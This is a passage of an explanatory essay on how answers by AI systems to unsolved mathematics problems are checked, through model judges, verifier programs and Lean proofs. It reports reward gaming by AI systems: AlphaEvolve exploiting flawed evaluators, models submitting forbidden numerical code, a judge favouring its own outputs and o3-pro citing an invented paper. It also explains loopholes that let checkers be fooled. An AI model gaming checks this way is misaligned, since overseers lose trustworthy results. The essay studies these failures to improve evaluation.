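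This makes it risky to let a company's model judge a contest that includes the company's other models. Nie and colleagues report that the o3 pipeline removed most of the over-optimism and no longer favoured OpenAI's models. That is good evidence that it treats companies more equally, but the measure they used can hide errors. In the main test, 64 answers were correct and the pipeline accepted 71, so its estimate of the overall success rate was nearly right, but only because its 49 false positives and 42 false negatives almost cancelled out.

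A validator that misjudges how many answers are right might still rank the models correctly. To test this, Nie and colleagues had six validators rank five answering models. Gemini, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each came first under at least one validator and fell several places under others. The strongest validator, the o3 pipeline, ranked the models in the same order as the answer key. Unsolved questions have no answer key to check the validators' rankings against, so UQ ranks models by the number of answers that people have verified.

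### A comparison with human reviewers

Nie and colleagues also compared the pipeline with human reviewers on 25 questions from UQ itself, 20 in mathematics and five in history, film and linguistics. Four models answered each question. The reviewers and the pipeline agreed on every answer from o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and on 92% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Nearly all of this agreement consists of rejections. The pipeline accepted three of the 100 answers, all from Gemini, and the reviewers accepted one of those three. The pipeline and the reviewers therefore agreed on 98 answers, but a validator that rejected everything would have agreed with the reviewers on 99. For a screen, precision, the share of accepted answers that reviewers confirm, matters most, but three answers are too few to estimate it.

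Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, suggests weaker agreement than the raw percentage does. It is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For Gemini's answers, two judges who accepted 12% and 4% at random would agree about 85% of the time. The observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of 0.47, which Nie and colleagues describe as moderate. Kappa is undefined for the other three models because both judges rejected all their answers.

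The reviewers also assessed the reasoning behind each of the pipeline's verdicts. They judged it sound for 96% to 100% of the answers from the other three models, but for only 76% of Gemini's answers, which were the hardest to dismiss.

### When right answers are rare

On the exam, 13% of the answers were right. The share is probably lower on unsolved questions, and this matters a great deal for precision. In the notation introduced earlier, the o3 pipeline has a recall r of 22/64, or 34%, and accepts a share f of 49/432, or 11%, of wrong answers. Suppose that 2% of the answers to a set of unsolved questions are right. Then

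precision = (0.34 × 0.02) / (0.34 × 0.02 + 0.11 × 0.98) ≈ 0.06.

Out of 1,000 answers, 20 would be right, and the pipeline would accept about seven of them along with about 111 of the 980 wrong ones. Experts would have 118 answers to read instead of 1,000, but only 6% of those would be right, and the pipeline would have rejected 13 of the 20 right answers.

When the pipeline accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right rise by a factor of r/f, or about 3. If those odds were very long to begin with, the answer is still probably wrong. At a base rate of 2%, the factor would have to be 49 for half of the accepted answers to be right. If the pipeline kept its recall of 34%, it could then accept only about seven in every 1,000 wrong answers.

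The calculation assumes that the pipeline has the same error rates on UQ as on the exam, but UQ's results show that it does not. The pipeline accepted 193 of the 4,000 UQ answers, so even if all 193 were wrong, its false-positive rate on UQ was only about 5%. The rate may be lower than on the exam because many UQ answers are long arguments, which give a validator more to criticize than short exam answers do. The same strictness may also have lowered recall, so a lower false-positive rate does not necessarily mean better precision. Reviewers later confirmed 10 of the 91 accepted answers they checked, or 11%, which is closer to 6% than to 31%.

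The false-positive rate also depends on which model wrote the answer. The pipeline accepted 75 of o3-pro's 500 answers, 44 of o3's, 25 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, six of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and none of GPT-4o's. At the false-positive rate measured on the exam, about 57 of GPT-4o's answers would have passed even if all 500 were wrong. UQ's selection method put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, but weaker models in general also tended to fail at earlier stages. A stronger model's wrong answers are probably more convincing, so a false-positive rate measured on one generation of models may be too low for the next.

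### Wrong answers that pass

Some of the false positives broke a rule in the correctness prompt, which instructs o3 to reject any answer that only says a problem is open. o3 accepted its own answer to a question about whether a standard method for solving logic puzzles is always fast on a certain class of easy ones, even though the answer began by saying that nobody knows. It also accepted an answer from o4-mini about the eigenvalues of graphs, which a human reviewer described as "a long winded way of saying 'I don't know.'" Both answers also contained pages of relevant mathematics, which may be why they passed.

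Invented references were a common reason for human reviewers to reject answers that the language model judges had passed. A MathOverflow user asked whether a certain mathematical structure, a topos, corresponds to a technique in the theory of computation. o3-pro's answer was yes, and it described a construction and cited several publications. One was "A note on effective sheaf models", listed as a 1994 paper in the *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society*. The reviewer looked up the cited volume and found no such paper.

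Nie and colleagues explain that the pipeline may miss false references because o3 judged the answers without browsing the web. A made-up paper with real authors, a real journal and a suitable title looks like a genuine paper that o3 doesn't remember, and the fact and logic prompt includes an instruction to lean towards accepting when unsure. Looking up the reference would help, but more rounds of reflection won't.

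Model judges may also accept a false premise. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which examines how models grade university-level proofs, describes an exercise that asked for a proof of an "if and only if" statement about networks, one direction of which was false. Some strong models gave a counterexample, and the model judges deducted marks for not proving the statement. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview deducted a tenth of the marks, even though its assessment described the answer as more insightful than the exercise. When a statement in abstract algebra was false, human graders gave the supposed proofs zero, while the model judges rewarded them.

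This weakness is more serious for unsolved questions than for exercises, because nobody knows whether an open conjecture is true, and a forum question may rest on an unnoticed mistake. If the premise is false, a judge that tends to accept it will rate an invented proof above a correct refutation.

### Errors in the answer key

All the precision figures from Humanity's Last Exam depend on an answer key that is often wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One on metal fatigue required the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles, and the key used 10 million, but one million is equally standard.

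In *HLE-Verified* by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), experts examined all 2,500 questions in the exam, with help from models that attempted each one several times. Only 668 questions were sound as published. Zhai and colleagues corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Not every corrected question had a wrong answer, because many faults were in the question's wording or the worked solution. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong.

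Errors in the answer key make validators look worse than they are, because a right answer that the key marks wrong counts as a false positive when the validator accepts it. Suppose that 35 of the 432 answers marked wrong in the o3 pipeline's test were right. That is 7% of all answers in the test, at the lower end of the gains that Zhai and colleagues found for other models. If the pipeline accepted these 35 at the same rate as other right answers, 12 of its 49 false positives would not be errors, and its precision would be 48% instead of 31%.

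This correction matters much less when right answers are rare. The pipeline's false-positive rate would fall only from 11% to 9%, and if 2% of answers were right, its precision would rise from 6% to 7%. The flaws in the exam cast doubt on how well the validators mark exam answers, but they hardly change how well the validators should be expected to do on unsolved questions.

### Model judges in 2026

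The models in UQ's tests date from 2024 and 2025. Newer judges do better in several published tests, but those tests are easier in ways that matter for judging answers without an answer key.

Having a correct proof to compare with gives a judge a large advantage. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three inexpensive models a reference proof and a marking scheme and had them grade 1,000 attempted proofs that people had already marked. When all three had to accept a proof, precision was 85.5%, so about one in seven of the proofs they accepted was wrong, even with a correct proof in front of them. A majority vote had the highest recall, 91.2%. Unanimity gave the most consistent results when Grayzel repeated the test, and Grayzel recommends it where avoiding false positives is important. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling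 Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, also require unanimity, accepting a solution only if none of eight reviews by a model finds a substantive error.

Two projects test model judges that have no reference proof to compare against. One of them, *LemmaBench* (2026), takes lemmas (smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem) from recent research papers and tests whether models can prove them. Mathematicians read 44 of the proofs that a model judge had accepted and confirmed 67% to 83% of them, depending on which model wrote them.

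*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 398 theorems from papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2026. Three separate runs of GPT-5.5 judge each proof, and at least two must accept it. One of the researchers read 10 accepted proofs, all written by GPT-5.5, and found every one correct. This is encouraging, but with so small a sample the true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%. UQ's findings on bias also apply, since the same model wrote and judged these proofs. To check how much the choice of judge matters, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score the same proofs.

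A separate step addresses part of the citation problem. Before the judging starts, it compares every result that a proof cites with the original statement in a fixed library of earlier papers. This should catch an invented paper or a misquoted theorem. It works because each problem comes with a list of the prior work that a solver might need, but nobody can draw up a complete list in advance for an unsolved question.

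Most of the gap between the newer judges' precision of 67% to 100% and the o3 pipeline's 31% could come from a higher base rate of right answers. The lemmas and theorems in these tests are all true and have published proofs, and current models can prove many of them. If half of the proofs in *LemmaBench* were right, a precision of 75% would mean that the judge accepted right proofs at three times the rate of wrong ones, about the same ratio as the o3 pipeline's. To know whether newer judges would do better on open problems, one would need to know what share of wrong proofs they accept, and checking only accepted proofs cannot show that.

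Other results from 2026 suggest that judging answers to very hard questions remains difficult. *FUSE* (2026) tests whether validators can pick the best of 50 answers to a question from Humanity's Last Exam. The test covers 649 questions for which at least one sampled answer was right, so a perfect judge would score 100%, leaving aside errors in the answer key. Picking an answer at random scored 52.1%. The best single validator, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, scored 53.5%, and even that figure is inflated because the researchers used the answer key to identify the best validator. A simple combination of several validators scored 51.4%, slightly worse than picking at random. FUSE, a more sophisticated method of combining validators without known answers, scored 54.3%.

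Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, reasoned that a correct solution to a problem should help with similar problems, as a good worked example does. They collected research-level problems from mathematicians, along with one or two easier variants of each whose answers the mathematicians knew. To judge a proposed solution, they showed it to a model and then asked the model to solve the variants. The solution's score was the share of attempts that succeeded.

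One problem about the symmetry group D₈ reduces to counting certain subsets of the group, of which there are 11,504. A wrong solution reduces the problem correctly to this count but confuses the subsets with another kind of object and gets 170. A variant of the problem replaces D₈ with another group, E₇. A model that imitates the wrong solution will probably make the same mistake on the variant, and a program can detect the error because the answer for E₇ is known.

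The method separated right solutions from wrong ones better than direct judging did. Son and colleagues measured how often a right solution scored higher than a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. Four open-weight models reached 66% to 71% when they judged the solutions directly and 71% to 80% when the score came from the variants. The gain was about 10 percentage points for three models and 2 for the fourth. None of the four was among the strongest models of the time, so the best commercial models might have judged better without the variants.

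The main obstacle to using this method on unsolved questions is finding the variants. Son and colleagues paid mathematicians about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions, and those mathematicians already knew how to solve the original. For an open problem, researchers would have to use special cases that someone has already solved. Methods that fail on the full problem may work on these cases, so a wrong solution could still help with all of them.

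## Programs that check a constructed answer

Verifier programs suit open problems whose solution is a particular object, such as a polynomial or a graph. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* that such problems have a generator-verifier gap, because the object is hard to find but easy to check. Unlike a language model judging an argument, the program does a fixed calculation and gives the same result every time.

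Most open problems call for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can check. Adamczewski and Bloom object that a benchmark of checkable objects has to leave all of these problems out. Epoch AI accepts that its own set leans towards concrete constructions and may involve little theory building. It also warns that AI systems may be unusually good at this sort of problem, in which case success would be weaker evidence of their ability in the rest of mathematics.

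### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which every two different rows are orthogonal. This means that if we multiply the two rows entry by entry and add up the products, we get 0. For a matrix H with n rows, the condition is HHᵀ = nI, where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped and I has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Here is one of order 4, with the 1s left out and only the signs shown:

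```
+  +  +  +
+  −  +  −
+  +  −  −
+  −  −  +
```

The second and third rows give 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The other five pairs of rows also give 0, so the matrix passes. If we change the last sign in the fourth row, that row gives 2 or −2 with each of the others, and the matrix fails.

The order n of a Hadamard matrix must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. For n greater than 2, flipping the signs of whole columns until the first row is all 1s keeps the rows orthogonal. Each column then has one of four patterns in the second and third rows: ++, +−, −+ or −−. If a, b, c and d are the numbers of columns with these patterns, the orthogonality of the first three rows gives a + b = c + d, a + c = b + d and a + d = b + c. All four numbers are therefore equal, so n = 4a.

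Mathematicians conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order that is a multiple of 4. For about twenty years, 668 was the smallest such order for which nobody had found one. A laptop can easily check a candidate of that order by testing whether all 222,778 pairs of rows are orthogonal, which takes about 149 million multiplications. But there are 2^446,224 ways to fill a 668-by-668 matrix with 1s and −1s, a number with more than 134,000 digits.

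Mathematicians narrow the search by looking for matrices built from circulant blocks, in which each row is the row above it shifted by one place, so the first row determines the rest. The matrix of order 668 that was eventually found has a border four entries wide and an array built from four circulant blocks of order 166. That still leaves 664 signs to choose, or about 10^200 combinations.

On 12 August 2026, Levent Alpöge and two colleagues announced Hadamard matrices of order 668 and of the eleven other open orders below 2,000. They published the matrices but not their method. In *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) confirmed all twelve by matrix multiplication, which they could do without knowing how the matrices were found.

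The check must be exact. Egan and colleagues mention an earlier matrix of order 668 in which the products of corresponding entries in any two different rows add up to a multiple of 64. It is a Hadamard matrix only if all those sums are 0.

A written proof that an object exists is harder to check than the object itself. Egan and colleagues found that two publications had stated a construction theorem without one of its conditions. As a result, mathematicians had wrongly considered the existence of matrices of orders 2076 and 6108 settled. Trying to write out the matrices would probably have exposed the missing condition. Both orders now have explicit matrices.

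### How Epoch AI runs FrontierMath: Open Problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems started as a pilot with 14 problems and grew to 50 on 31 July 2026. According to Epoch AI, some verifier programs only check a whole-number solution to an equation, while others use specialised mathematical software.

Epoch AI tests a verifier program on solved variants of the open problem, because the open problem has no known correct answers. *Inverse Galois*, the problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, has a warm-up version that asks for a polynomial of degree 22 whose symmetries form the group M₂₂. These symmetries are the rearrangements of the polynomial's roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them. Mathematicians already know how to construct such polynomials. A program that accepts a known answer to the warm-up has passed a useful test, but an answer to the open problem may take a form that nobody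 anticipated.

For the July launch, Epoch AI ran each model four times on every problem. A model could use Python, a command line and web search, and could write up to a million tokens per attempt. If the verifier program accepts an answer, Epoch AI notes this on the problem's page, but it adds the problem to its main chart of solved problems only after a mathematician confirms the solution. This review can catch wrong answers that the program accepted, but it can't recover right answers that the program rejected.

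Epoch AI wants the collection to be a "denominator" for AI results in mathematics, a fixed list against which to count successes. In June 2026, however, it stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website. Readers can still see which problems remain unsolved, but not how often each model has tried them.

### Algorithms tested on a finite number of cases

Some problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number, and a program cannot check infinitely many numbers. For these problems, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm and runs it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a brute-force search. Success is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, but not a proof.

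The first problem in the set that an AI system solved was of this kind. It concerns hypergraphs, which are collections of points together with groups of those points called edges. For a given n, the aim is to build a hypergraph with as many points as possible, each in at least one edge, such that for any selection of edges, at most n points lie in exactly one of the selected edges.

For n = 2, three points with the edges {1,2} and {2,3} will do. Selecting either edge gives a count of two, and selecting both also gives two, because point 2 then lies in both edges. For larger n, mathematicians had a general construction with kₙ points, where k₁ = 1 and

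kₙ = ⌊n/2⌋ + k₍⌊n/2⌋₎ + k₍⌊(n+1)/2⌋₎.

The symbols ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The formula gives 3 points for n = 2 and 43 for n = 15. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* asks for an algorithm that beats kₙ by a constant factor, starting no later than n = 15, so it must reach at least 44 points there. The algorithm must finish within ten minutes on a typical laptop for any n up to 100.

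The problem came from Will Brian of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, it was a conjecture from a 2019 paper he wrote with Paul Larson, and the two had tried to solve it several times since. Brian guessed that an expert would need one to three months to solve it. In March 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian confirmed it and said he had wondered about the same approach, but it had seemed hard to work out.

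Epoch AI then gave the problem to six other models, with four attempts each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved it twice and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, while GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking never did. Epoch AI did not check whether the three successful models could also prove the general result. Their algorithms passed the program's test, but this does not show that the algorithms beat kₙ for every large n.

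Epoch AI says it accepts such evidence because doing so greatly widens the choice of problems. Its example is factoring, or splitting a whole number into primes. Experts believe that nobody can factor certain large numbers within a set time without a mathematical breakthrough. A model that factored one in that time would almost certainly have found something important, even without a proof that its method always works. Epoch AI says it has tried to tune the programs so that a pass is "essentially certain" to mean an interesting solution, and it expects to adjust them further.

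On 31 July, Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem after deciding that it had never been notable enough. Epoch AI's lowest notability tier requires a problem to be at least ten years old, and this one dated from 2019. The correction may be right, but it came after a model had solved the problem. In the pilot, Epoch AI had described the benchmark as essentially a preregistration of how interesting the problems were, meant to avoid changing the standard later. If organisers scrutinise the importance of solved problems more than that of unsolved ones, the benchmark will make AI systems look less capable than they are.

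### Formulas matched to decimal places

HorizonMath, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has 113 problems in its current version, up from the 101 that Adamczewski and Bloom counted. Ten have known solutions and are used for calibration, and the other 103 are unsolved. Unlike Epoch AI, Wang and colleagues publish their verifier programs.

Some of the problems ask for an object that nobody has found, and others for an object that beats a published record. The majority ask for a closed form, which is a finite formula made from standard constants and functions. One of these concerns a constant I₀ that comes from a calculation about spinors, objects used in geometry and physics. Its definition is a complicated integral, with a value of about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

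I₀ = Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. To check such a formula, a program calculates the constant to high precision by another route and compares the digits. It accepts a match to 20 digits, or to as many as are reliably known if that is fewer.

Whether 20 matching digits mean much depends on how much freedom the formula allows. For example, there are more than 10^29 sums of the form a + bπ + ce + dγ, where e and γ are standard constants and a, b, c and d are integers of up to seven digits. These sums are so closely packed that at least one will probably match any given number of moderate size to 20 decimal places. The formula for I₀ contains only small numbers and matches to 140 digits, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the formula were wrong. Wang and colleagues also give a derivation of it. They acknowledge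 that without a proof, even a formula that passes the numerical check is only a strong conjecture.

A model can also get the right digits without finding a formula, for example by returning code that evaluates the integral numerically. Wang and colleagues forbid this and use a language model to check answers for prohibited operations. GPT-5.4 Pro officially solved eight of the 113 problems. Another 43 of its answers matched numerically but were flagged, so it would have scored about 51 on the numerical check alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved ten and had 50 answers flagged.

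A score on the closed-form problems therefore depends on both a validator and a verifier program. Wang and colleagues admit that the validator may miss a subtle loophole or reject an unusual but legitimate formula. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved seven of the calibration problems and six of the unsolved ones, and experts in the relevant fields verified those six solutions. This reduces the concern about false positives, but the six would not include any correct answers that the validator rejected.

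The other two types of problem avoid this difficulty when the answer is a finite object. One such problem is to find three Latin squares of order 10, which are 10-by-10 grids with each digit once in every row and column. Overlaying any two of the squares must produce all 100 ordered pairs of digits. A program can check a proposed trio exactly, although nobody knows whether one exists.

### Scores without a known maximum

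In computer science, the open question is often how good a solution can be. *FrontierCS* (2025) collects 156 problems whose best possible answer nobody knows. One is to pack polyominoes, shapes made of squares joined along their edges, as densely as possible. A program can confirm that a packing is valid and measure its density, so it can rank any two packings, but it cannot determine how far the better one is from the optimum.

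*FrontierCS 2* (2026) uses research code instead. For each of its 48 tasks, the organisers took the code released with a published paper, deleted the part that contained the paper's contribution, and asked AI agents to do better than the missing part. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of 12 agents and passed 58% of its runs. The tasks aren't strictly unsolved, because a human solution exists, but a submission can do better than it. Agents can submit changes at any time and get a score on a development set of tests. The final tests stay private, which makes it harder for an agent to pass with code that works only on the development tests.

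Such precautions matter most when a system can try thousands of answers against the same checking program. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, a language model writes variations on a program, an evaluator scores what each variation produces, and the model then varies the programs with better scores. If the evaluator has a flaw that raises scores, this process will tend to favor programs that exploit it.

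Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and report a "cheating phenomenon". In some cases, AlphaEvolve exploited an evaluator that tested a function only at separate points, although the mathematics required the function to be positive everywhere. If the points were the multiples of 1/1000, for example, the function cos(2000πx) − 1/2 would pass because it equals 1/2 at every one of them, but it equals −3/2 halfway between neighbouring points and is negative over much of its domain. AlphaEvolve also exploited evaluators that relied on cheap, unreliable language models.

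Even a sound evaluator checks only the cases it runs. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, relies on mathematicians to design scores that reflect the intended problem and to generalize a pattern in the test cases and prove it.

That last step varies greatly in difficulty. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) in spaces with finitely many points. In three dimensions, it found a construction that worked for many primes. Deep Think, another Google system, then produced a proof and a formula for the size of the sets, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the mathematicians had no exact formula to compare with the measured sizes, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so they had to check it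 by hand.

### Right answers that the program would miss

On the day Epoch AI expanded its benchmark to 50 problems, it withdrew two because their verifier programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One problem asked for a surface with many singularities, points where it is not smooth. A month earlier, Epoch AI had disclosed that the verifier for this problem could not yet handle one of the methods a solver might use. The other problem asked for an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that it can be undone by passing one strand through another once. In the pilot, this problem had the highest notability rating, "Breakthrough".

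Adamczewski and Bloom take these withdrawals as evidence that custom-made verifier programs are prone to error. Epoch AI's tests on solved variants evidently did not prevent these errors. No model had officially solved either problem, so the models' recorded failures may not mean much.

Limits on time and size can also make a program reject a valid answer to the underlying mathematical question. The M₂₃ problem requires every coefficient to have fewer than 100 digits, so a polynomial with longer coefficients could answer the question mathematicians care about and still fail. The hypergraph algorithm had to be fast as well as correct. Without such limits, however, a program might never finish checking an answer.

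In September 2026, Epoch AI also removed a problem that asked for a counterexample involving stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, which are numbers from algebra. It was no longer confident enough that there was a counterexample small enough for its program to check. Mathematicians still have to check any proof that no such counterexample exists, since a program cannot confirm it.

For the pilot, Epoch AI aimed for problems that contributors thought at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated. Many mathematicians who gave probabilities between 50% and 80% were very unsure. Epoch AI argues that a few unsolvable problems do little harm because solving any one problem is meaningful regardless of the rest. It suggests describing results in terms such as "several moderately interesting problems, but no major advances". Such a description is reliable evidence of what models have done but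 weaker evidence of what they cannot do, because more of the major problems may be impossible or have faulty checking programs.

### Who solved the problem

A verifier program tests an object regardless of where it came from. Epoch AI also wants to know whether an AI system supplied the main ideas, and for this it relies on people's accounts of their own work.

The M₂₃ problem was the hardest to classify as solved by humans or by AI. M₂₃ was the last of the 26 sporadic groups, a list of exceptional finite groups, for which nobody had found a polynomial with the right symmetries. UConn's *Kyu-Hwan Lee and collaborators solve outstanding problem in Galois theory* credits the solution to six mathematicians. One of them said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Another wrote that some of the most important decisions were human judgements.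 On 11 August 2026, Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans because it was not clear that AI had contributed the core ideas.

A day later, Epoch AI marked the problem of finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668 as provisionally solved by AI. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had credited two colleagues "and of course claude", Anthropic's model. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) wrote of the same result that "humans have found a Hadamard matrix". He liked seeing mathematics published in a single tweet, though it annoyed some colleagues.

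The matrices give only a few clues about the method. Egan and colleagues found that at five of the twelve orders, the numbers had an unusually regular structure, which suggests that the search was restricted to sequences with that structure. They found no sign of this restriction at order 668. The matrix does not show whether Claude or a person thought of the search, or how much computing it took. In its pilot, Epoch AI had warned that a company might solve a problem by running a known kind of search on a supercomputer for a month, with less mathematical insight than the problem seemed to need.

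The two rulings show a weakness in relying on authors' accounts. The M₂₃ team described the human contribution in some detail, and AI got no credit for the solution, but the Hadamard team had given almost no details, and AI was credited with the solution, at least for the time being. Mathematicians at an AI company also have an interest in how much credit its model gets.

On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. It said that in several cases people had actively directed an AI system and would probably not have succeeded without it. Epoch AI changed the status of several problems, which its change log does not list. M₂₃ seems to fit the new label. For analyses that allow only two categories, Epoch AI now recommends counting such solutions as AI solutions, whereas its earlier policy counted them as human.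 The number of AI solutions on a chart could therefore rise in September even if no more problems were solved.

### Paid access to the verifier programs

Anyone can buy access to Epoch AI's verifier programs, but so far only OpenAI has. Epoch AI says the income funds more problems. It also says that it alone owns this benchmark, although OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath. Solvers without access can email a solution to Epoch AI, which will try to run the verifier on it promptly.

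A company that buys access to a verifier program can test as many attempts as it likes, though it doesn't learn an answer, because Epoch AI has none. It could use the program as the evaluator in a search like AlphaEvolve's, or reward a model during training for answers that pass. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done either. But because Epoch AI retires a problem once somebody solves it, being able to test more attempts could determine which company's model gets the credit. A model that makes repeated attempts would also be more likely to find a flaw in the program, which is one reason to have a mathematician confirm each solution.

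Under the terms of sale, buyers must report any success to Epoch AI and to the mathematician who contributed the problem, and all three share the right to publish. The published terms do not require buyers to report failures, so there may be no record of how many attempts a buyer's solution took. Comparisons between companies are more reliable when based on Epoch AI's own runs, in which every model gets four attempts.

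The value of access to the checking programs depends on the problem. A few lines of code can check a Hadamard matrix, and a researcher at Anthropic, which had not bought access, led the team that found the one of order 668. For problems whose programs took experts a long time to write, a company without access would have to write its own or send solutions to Epoch AI one at a time.

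## Formal proofs checked by computer

Verifier programs can't check proofs of general statements, but other software can if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, which FrontierMath Erdős uses.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people or AI systems can write definitions, statements and proofs as code. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics. The user usually writes tactics, which are commands such as "apply this theorem" or "use induction". Lean turns these into a complete proof in its basic logic, which a core program called the kernel then checks. Because of this check, a faulty tactic can't get an invalid proof accepted. Lean also has a shared library of definitions and proved theorems, Mathlib, so users can apply standard results without proving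 them again.

The Erdős–Straus conjecture, one of the 68 in the benchmark, can be written in Lean like this:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :` | Let n be a whole number greater than 2. |
| `∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧` | Then there are whole numbers x, y and z, with 1 ≤ x < y < z, such that |
| `(4 / n : ℚ) = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z` | 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z, where all the terms are fractions. |
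| `:= by sorry` | The proof is missing. |

To solve the problem, a model has to replace the word `sorry` with a proof that the kernel accepts.

The symbol ℚ in the third line makes Lean use fractions. Without it, Lean would use whole-number division, which rounds down, so 4/n would be 0 for every n above 4. Taking x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4 would make the other side 0 as well. For n = 3 and n = 4, changing x to 1 would make both sides 1. Omitting the symbol would therefore replace a famous open problem with an easy exercise, and the kernel would accept the solution.

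If Lean's kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Jiang and colleagues stress that this doesn't establish whether the statement matches the intended problem, or whether the result is new or important.

### The statements and the checker in FrontierMath Erdős

For 50 of the 68 conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom used formal statements from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the library contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures and the rest are solved problems and simple supporting facts. When the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one he thought represented it best.

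An AI system wrote the other 18 statements, and Bloom compared each with the original problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes these statements as fairly simple but warns that the team are not Lean experts and that there may be errors. At the launch on 1 September, Epoch AI was still looking for more experts to review them.

Models submit their proofs to Comparator, a checker that the organisation behind Lean designed to withstand deliberate cheating. It accepts a proof only under these conditions:

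- The proof is of exactly the statement that the organisers wrote, and the submission has not changed any definition that the statement depends on.
- It uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.
- The kernel accepts the whole proof when Comparator runs it again from scratch, separately from the model's own working environment.

The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* lists what users still have to trust, including the kernel, the software that isolates the submission, and the organisers' statement of the theorem. Users can add a second kernel, so a false proof would have to get past both.

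The documentation also warns about problems that leave part of the statement blank. Suppose a solver is meant to fill the blank in "The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to ___" with "true" or "false" and prove the resulting statement. The solver could instead write "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Someone therefore has to inspect the answer as well as run the checker. The Erdős benchmark avoids this problem by requiring a proof of a fixed conjecture or of its negation.

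### Results on the 68 conjectures

Each model made one attempt at each conjecture and had to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. The models had no internet access, but they could use mathematical software and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

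GPT-6 Astra disproved #74, on almost bipartite graphs, in 15 hours for $218, and proved #126 in 16 hours for $247. Problem #126 is about the number of primes that divide at least one sum of two different numbers from any set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Pál Turán proved in 1934 that this number is at least a constant times log n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster than log n. GPT-6 Astra proved that it is at least a constant times √n.

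Two successes against none in 68 attempts could easily be luck. But GPT-6 Astra solved both problems again every time Epoch AI reran it, five more times on #74 and three more on #126, so its own successes were not flukes. The other models had only one attempt at each problem, so we don't know how often they would succeed.

Epoch AI intended to limit each attempt to $300, but attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom tracked its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. To correct for this, they counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of #1. The correction doesn't account for how the model might have worked differently if it had known its true budget.

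That disproof counts only towards GPT-6 Astra's total of five conjectures across all attempts, which Epoch AI does not treat as a benchmark score.

Problem #1 concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ form such a set, and its largest member is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős asked whether the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best earlier construction, it was about 0.22 times 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra showed that the answer is no, because the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as we like if n is large enough.

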